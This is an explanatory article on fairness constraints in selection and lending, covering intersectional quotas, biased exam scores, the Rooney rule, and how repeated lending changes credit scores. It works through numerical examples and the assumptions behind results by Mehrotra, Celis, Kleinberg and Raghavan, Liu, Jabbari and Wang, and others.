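People who belong to two disadvantaged groups may face both biases. In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) multiply the two, so if one bias alone would reduce a person's score to 90% of true value and the other to 80%, both together reduce it to 72%. They compare separate floors for each group, such as women and Black candidates, with floors for each combination of the two.

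Separate floors for women and for Black candidates let the selector choose which combinations of gender and race to favour. Suppose 50 Black women, 50 other women, 50 Black men and 50 other men compete for 100 places. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each of the four groups, and the biases against women and against Black candidates are equal and extreme.

| Rule | Other men | Other women | Black men | Black women | Share of the best true total |
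|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 83% |
| At least 50 women and 50 Black candidates | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 67% |
| At least 33 women and 33 Black candidates | 50 | 17 | 17 | 16 | 89% |
| At least 25 from each combination | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

The second rule does worse than no rule, even though it looks proportional. Each Black woman counts towards both floors, so the selector can meet both with 50 Black women and give the other 50 places to the men it overrates. It therefore selects everyone in two of the four combinations of race and gender, including the weakest candidates, and nobody in the other two.

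Mehrotra and colleagues prove that separate floors can keep no more than about eight-ninths of the true total in this case. Their result for milder bias is much weaker. When half of the pool is selected and the four combinations are of equal size, they prove a minimum shortfall of less than 0.2%. Near-proportional floors on every combination recover almost all of the true total in a large pool, whatever the bias. In a small pool, a combination may have too few members for a floor to have much effect.

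### Selectors who can correct the scores

The favourable results assume that the selector cannot correct the scores. In the six-place example, a selector who knows that the scores understate B by 20 points can add 20 to each B score and choose four people from A and two from B. The true total is then 517, and equal representation would lower it by 9. In the example with unequal noise, a selector who discounts the noisier scores reaches an average true quality of 122.1, and parity would lower it by about one point.

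Celis and colleagues give several reasons why correcting biased scores may fail. Training interviewers to recognise their own bias has had limited success. An organisation that wants to rescale the scores itself may not know by how much. Rescaling also fails against interviewers who discriminate openly, because they can give one group scores as low as they like. A floor still works in that case as long as the interviewers rank people correctly within each group. It does not help if a hostile manager makes the final decision and can reject everyone added to the shortlist because of the floor.

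Legal limits on using group membership are a weaker argument for preferring a constraint. A quota also uses group membership, so a law that forbids adjusting scores by group will often forbid the quota too.

### One set of exam scores, opposite conclusions

The models also assume that the groups have the same distribution of true value. Celis et al. and Emelianov et al. both used the 2009 entrance exam results for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which are highly selective engineering schools. The data cover 384,977 candidates, about a quarter of them women. Men averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2.

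If the scores are accurate, reserving more places for women than they would win on their scores lowers the average quality of the students admitted. Celis and colleagues assume that an Indian entrance exam understates women's ability, because girls in India have less access to schooling. To estimate true value, they raise women's scores until the average matches men's, and then model the filling of 10,000 places. Women would get about 10% of these places by observed score. Reserving between 11% and 19.4% for women raises the average true value of those admitted, and 15% raises it most. Proportional representation, at about 25%, would lower it even under this assumption, because women's adjusted scores are less spread out than men's and a smaller share of them reach the top.

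Emelianov and colleagues treated the exam scores as true quality and added artificial noise to represent an imperfect assessment. When the noise was much larger for women, parity raised average quality by up to about 30%. When the noise was about the same for both groups, parity lowered quality by around 2% if few candidates were selected, because more men had very high scores.

A selector cannot tell from the scores alone whether they are biased. In the last row of the six-place table, B's scores are 20 points below their original values. If bias explains the whole drop, the rule gains 13 points, but if B's candidates really are 20 points weaker, it loses 47. If 12 of the 20 points are bias and 8 are real, the rule loses 47 − 3 × 12 = 11 points.

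Past decisions have the same limitation. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the bias factor from a firm that hires one person a year. If N of m hires came from group X and α is the same every year, the estimate is

β = ((m/N − 1)α)^(1/(1+δ)).

With equal groups and δ = 1, a firm that hired from X in four years out of 20 has an estimated bias factor of 2. This estimate assumes that both groups have the same potential. If people in X had half the potential, an unbiased firm would be expected to produce the same record. With two finalists, the person the Rooney rule adds would be worth 4.5% more than the person replaced if the firm is biased, but about 48% less if the difference in potential is real.

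### What outcome data can settle

Comparing how people with the same score perform after selection can distinguish these explanations. If the scores understate B by 20 points, members of B will outperform members of A with the same score by the equivalent of 20 points. If the bias is proportional, the difference will grow with the score. If one group's scores are noisier, performance will rise less steeply with the score in that group. In the example with an average of 100, ten extra points on the test predict ten points of true quality in B but only 3.6 in A. If the scores are accurate, people with equal scores will perform equally well in both groups.

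Comparing the average performance of everyone selected from each group is less reliable, because a more biased employer can hire worse people on average from the group it disfavours, even though they must clear a higher bar. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which one candidate applies from the disfavoured group, X, and one from the other group, and each is equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. If a department hires the candidate from X only when that person is more than twice as good as the other, its hires from X are worth 10 on average. If it requires them to be more than three times as good, the average falls to 9.

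Employers and universities rarely see how the people they turn away would have performed, and those people include everyone a quota would add. The relationship between scores and performance above the cut-off may not hold below it. The Chilean admissions study had to assume that the relationship between scores and grades continued in a straight line below the cut-off. An institution can test this by admitting some applicants from just below the cut-off, ideally at random and from both groups, and tracking their results.

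The measure of performance must also be free of the bias in the scores. If supervisors underrate members of B by as much as the interviewers did, people with equal scores will receive equal ratings, and the biased scores will look accurate.

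## What happens when selection is repeated

A selection can change the pool for the next one. For example, a borrower becomes a safer customer after repaying a loan and a riskier one after defaulting. If a rule narrows the gap between two groups in one round, it will usually lose less utility in the next. In the earlier example of two large, normally distributed groups, halving the distance between their means cut the utility loss from demographic parity by about three-quarters. Whether a rule narrows or widens the gap depends largely on what happens to the additional people it selects.

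### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues model one round of lending and its effect on credit scores. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment raises the score by c₊ and default changes it by a negative amount c₋, so a loan changes the score on average by

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The outcome curve plots the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that gets loans. People who get no loan keep their scores, so the curve starts at zero. A bank that lends to the highest scorers first reaches people who are less and less likely to repay as it lends to more of the group, so the curve rises, peaks and then falls, sometimes below zero. Liu and colleagues call a positive change "improvement", no change "stagnation" and a negative change "decline".

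In the simulation, a repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score and a default removes 150, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to break even. On average, a loan to a borrower between these two thresholds raises the borrower's score but loses the bank money.

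Suppose the disadvantaged group, B, has 100 members, and a repaid loan earns the bank 1:

| Chance of repayment | People | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected score change per loan | Change in B's mean if the bank lends down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.75 | +63.75 | +6.4 |
| 85% | 10 | 0.25 | +41.25 | +10.5 |
| 75% | 20 | −0.25 | +18.75 | +14.3 |
| 60% | 20 | −1 | −15 | +11.3 |
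| 40% | 40 | −2 | −60 | −12.8 |

An unconstrained bank lends to 20% of group B. This lending cannot lower the group's mean, because everyone the bank accepts gains on average. Liu and colleagues prove this for any bank whose threshold is at least as high as the score above which borrowers gain on average. Lending to 40% of the group would raise its mean most. Above about 61%, the group gains less than it would from the unconstrained bank, and above about 79% its mean falls.

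### When parity lends too widely

Because the bank weighs the groups by size when it sets the common lending rate, losses on B count for less when B is a smaller part of the population. Suppose 90% of group A have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 40% chance:

| B's share of the population | Lending rate under parity | Change in B's mean score | Share of profit the bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
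| One half | 40% | +14.3 | 55% |
| One third | 60% | +11.3 | 48% |
| 18% | 90% | −6.8 | 27% |

The bank loses the smallest share of its profit in the row where B's mean score falls, so a low one-round cost does not show that parity helps B. Parity helps B most in the first row, but it also cuts lending to A there from 90% to 40%, which more than halves the rise in A's mean score.

Liu and colleagues prove that if lending to B at A's unconstrained rate would lower B's mean, demographic parity lowers it whenever B is a small enough share of the population. The danger is smaller if the bank underestimates B's chances of repayment, because it then lends to fewer people in B with or without the rule.

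The researchers tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers making up 18% of the population and white borrowers 82%. When a default lost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Unconstrained lending and equal recall, which equalises lending rates among people who would repay, did not. When a default lost ten times the profit, none of the policies lowered the mean, because a loan then needs about a 91% chance of repayment to break even and the bank lends cautiously to everyone. The scores and repayment rates come from real data, but the researchers chose the sizes of the score changes.

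They also propose a more direct policy, which raises B's mean as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example where B is 18% of the population, the bank could lend to 40% of B and leave A's loans unchanged. It would lose 1.6% of its profit instead of 27%, and B's mean would rise by 14.3 points instead of falling by 6.8.

### Investing over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang extend their lending model to repeated rounds. Their fairness rule still limits the gap between the groups' mean scores to α and does not require equal lending rates. They use the term "investment candidates" for people, such as those with a 75% chance of repayment, on whom the lender expects to lose money now while their scores rise. An investment policy lends to these candidates and to profitable borrowers, and turns away anyone whose score would fall on average. Most borrowers in both groups eventually reach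 the maximum score. The lender bears the early losses once and then earns the full profit on each loan.

The first theorem covers a lender that updates scores after every loan and keeps lending only to people who have always repaid. Suppose A's advantage among people worth lending to is more than h points. After enough rounds, the gap in means shrinks by at least h/2 with probability at least 99%. The price of fairness approaches a small multiple of the highest default probability among people worth lending to, provided α is large enough to allow for the scores of those who never get loans.

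The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Everyone worth lending to must have a default probability of at most h/(N × the maximum score), where N is a large constant. With h = 10, a 100-point scale and N = 10, the limit is 1%. Each repayment must also cut the default probability by at least two-thirds. If a default loses the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, every investment candidate, meaning a borrower whose first loan is expected to lose money, defaults more than 20% of the time, so the first condition excludes them all. The theorem then applies only to a lender whose borrowers are all profitable from the start, and such a lender makes no real investment.

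In the second theorem, the lender makes many loans to each person before updating the score. The gap can become as small as desired, and the price of fairness falls to zero. The theorem requires the expected score change to be a positive whole number at every score, which rules out the borrowers who caused the decline in Liu and colleagues' model. It also requires at least 5(C⁺ − C⁻) log T loans to each person per update over T rounds, where C⁺ and C⁻ are the score changes after repayment and default. If repayment adds 2 points and default removes 14, then over 100 rounds the lender must make about 370 loans to each person before each update.

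Both results concern very long horizons. In the proofs, apart from the small default term, the share of utility lost is at most

(T₀/T) × (1 + (U⁺ − U⁻)/U*),

where T₀ is the number of rounds borrowers take to reach the maximum score and U* is the profit per loan after that. If a repayment earns 2 and a default loses 2, the bound is 3T₀/T. A borrower who starts at 70 and gains 2 points a round needs 15 rounds to reach 100. The bound is then 45% over 100 rounds and 4.5% over 1,000. A lender that values early profits more than late ones would lose a larger share.

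Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with 70% in group A and 30% in group B, and starting means of 90 and 70 respectively. They compared the investment policy with three other lending policies: one that maximised immediate profit, one that limited the gap to α = 0.01, and one that forced the expected gap to zero in every round. Averaged over five runs, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than each of the others. They plot these results but don't give the final numbers.

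The paper's listed parameters suggest a less encouraging explanation. The lender gains 2 from a repayment and loses 2 from a default, while the borrower's score rises by 2 or falls by 14. A borrower with a score of 70 repays 70% of the time, so on average the loan earns the lender 0.8 and lowers the score by 2.8 points. The profit-maximising lender therefore makes loans that lower its customers' expected scores, contrary to the paper's assumption that profitable loans do not lower scores. If the simulation used these values, the investment policy avoided this damage by initially rejecting almost everyone in B, since a loan raises the expected score only for borrowers who start above 87.5.

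The credit-score data appear only in one-round tests, so the long-run results were not tested on real scores. In those one-round tests, the price of fairness reached zero at a larger α than in the simulated data.

### Evaluators who learn from their choices

Repeated selection can also change the panel's bias. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) studies how the bias factor in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model changes over repeated rounds. The factor is a multiplier between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias. The panel draws it from a beta distribution with mean a/(a + b). After each round, the panel multiplies a by the ratio of the shortlist's true total to its observed total.

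If a = 4 and b = 2, the average factor is 0.667. A shortlist of ten people who are each worth 90 is worth 900 in total. If one of them comes from the disfavoured group and looks worth 60, the shortlist looks worth 870, and the average factor rises to 0.674. With four such people, it rises to 0.698. With none, the panel learns nothing and the average factor stays at 0.667.

Celis and colleagues prove that reserving ℓ of k places guarantees a rate of learning that depends on 1/(k − ℓ + 1) and not on the number of applicants. If no places are reserved and true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rate is at most roughly proportional to (ln n)/n for n applicants. Increasing the number of applicants from 100 to 10,000 lowers that limit fiftyfold. However, the model assumes that both groups have the same distribution of true value, so the panel can never find evidence that supports its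 bias.

They also ran an experiment with 76 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. In each of 25 rounds, participants chose 10 of 100 coloured tiles and earned a bonus based on the true values of the tiles they chose. Half the tiles were red and half blue, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 100. The displayed values contained small random errors, and those of blue tiles were also cut to two-thirds. After each round, participants saw the true values of their chosen tiles. The rule required 39 of the participants to choose at least one blue tile.

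| Average over the last 15 rounds | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tiles chosen | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Blue tiles beyond the required number | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| True value, as a share of an informed chooser's | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The rule brought choices closer to the unbiased average of five blue tiles, and the required tile accounts for only part of the difference. But the rule did not raise the true value of the tiles chosen. The colour mix matters little to that value, because someone who took only the ten highest red tiles would still have got about 94% of the informed chooser's total. Participants in both conditions did worse than that, so they must have passed over better tiles of the same colour. The experiment is better evidence about learning than about the rule's effect on utility.

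Real panels rarely get such clear feedback, and they get none about people they reject. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equality in the whole population. For example, a lender's borrowers from two groups could repay at the same rate even if the groups as a whole would repay at very different rates.

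### When the one-round loss is misleading

| Study | What repeats | What changes | Whose utility counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One round of lending, followed by a score update | Borrowers' scores | The bank's profit, with the group's mean score measured separately |
| Jabbari and Wang | Lending over many rounds | Borrowers' scores | The lender's total profit, with every round weighted equally |
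| Celis and colleagues | Shortlisting from a new pool each round | The panel's bias | The true value of the shortlist |

The one-round loss overstates the long-run cost if selection improves the people a rule brings in and the selector later benefits. Suppose group A's mean score is half a standard deviation above group B's, the groups are equal in size and the selector takes a tenth of the pool. The selected people average 2.06 standard deviations above B's original mean without a rule and 2.01 under parity. If parity then raised every score in B by a quarter of a standard deviation, later selections under the rule would average 2.13, and the selector would recover the first loss in the next round. If B's scores fell by a quarter instead, later selections would average 1.88, and the one-round loss would greatly understate the cost.

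*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies when a fairer policy can eventually benefit the lender too. A loan to a disadvantaged borrower at the lender's break-even point costs the lender nothing today, so lending slightly more to that group eventually pays off if the loan leaves the borrower a better customer than a refusal would. In the paper's example with a break-even point of 80%, the loan raises the borrower's expected score by 30 points. Under demographic parity, the lender may also have to lend less to the advantaged group, so its gain from lending to the disadvantaged group must exceed the resulting loss.

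The lender may still gain from changes that harm borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues show that if the lender's objective is accuracy, its results can improve when people become less creditworthy, because refusing them becomes the correct decision.

Selection may also affect who applies. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues, 2024) examines the hypothesis that slightly favouring under-represented applicants increases their numbers in later rounds. This effect would matter most for equal-representation constraints, which can reduce utility solely because one group is small. But an institution that selects each person only once may bear the whole loss while later employers receive the benefit.

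A fixed number of places adds a loss that both lending models omit, since they let the lender make any number of loans. Moving a loan from someone in A with a 95% chance of repayment to someone in B with a 75% chance reduces the expected rise in scores from 63.75 points to 18.75. The one-round loss does not include this lost growth. But if the borrower in A is already at the top of the scale, their score cannot rise, so moving the loan raises the expected total score.
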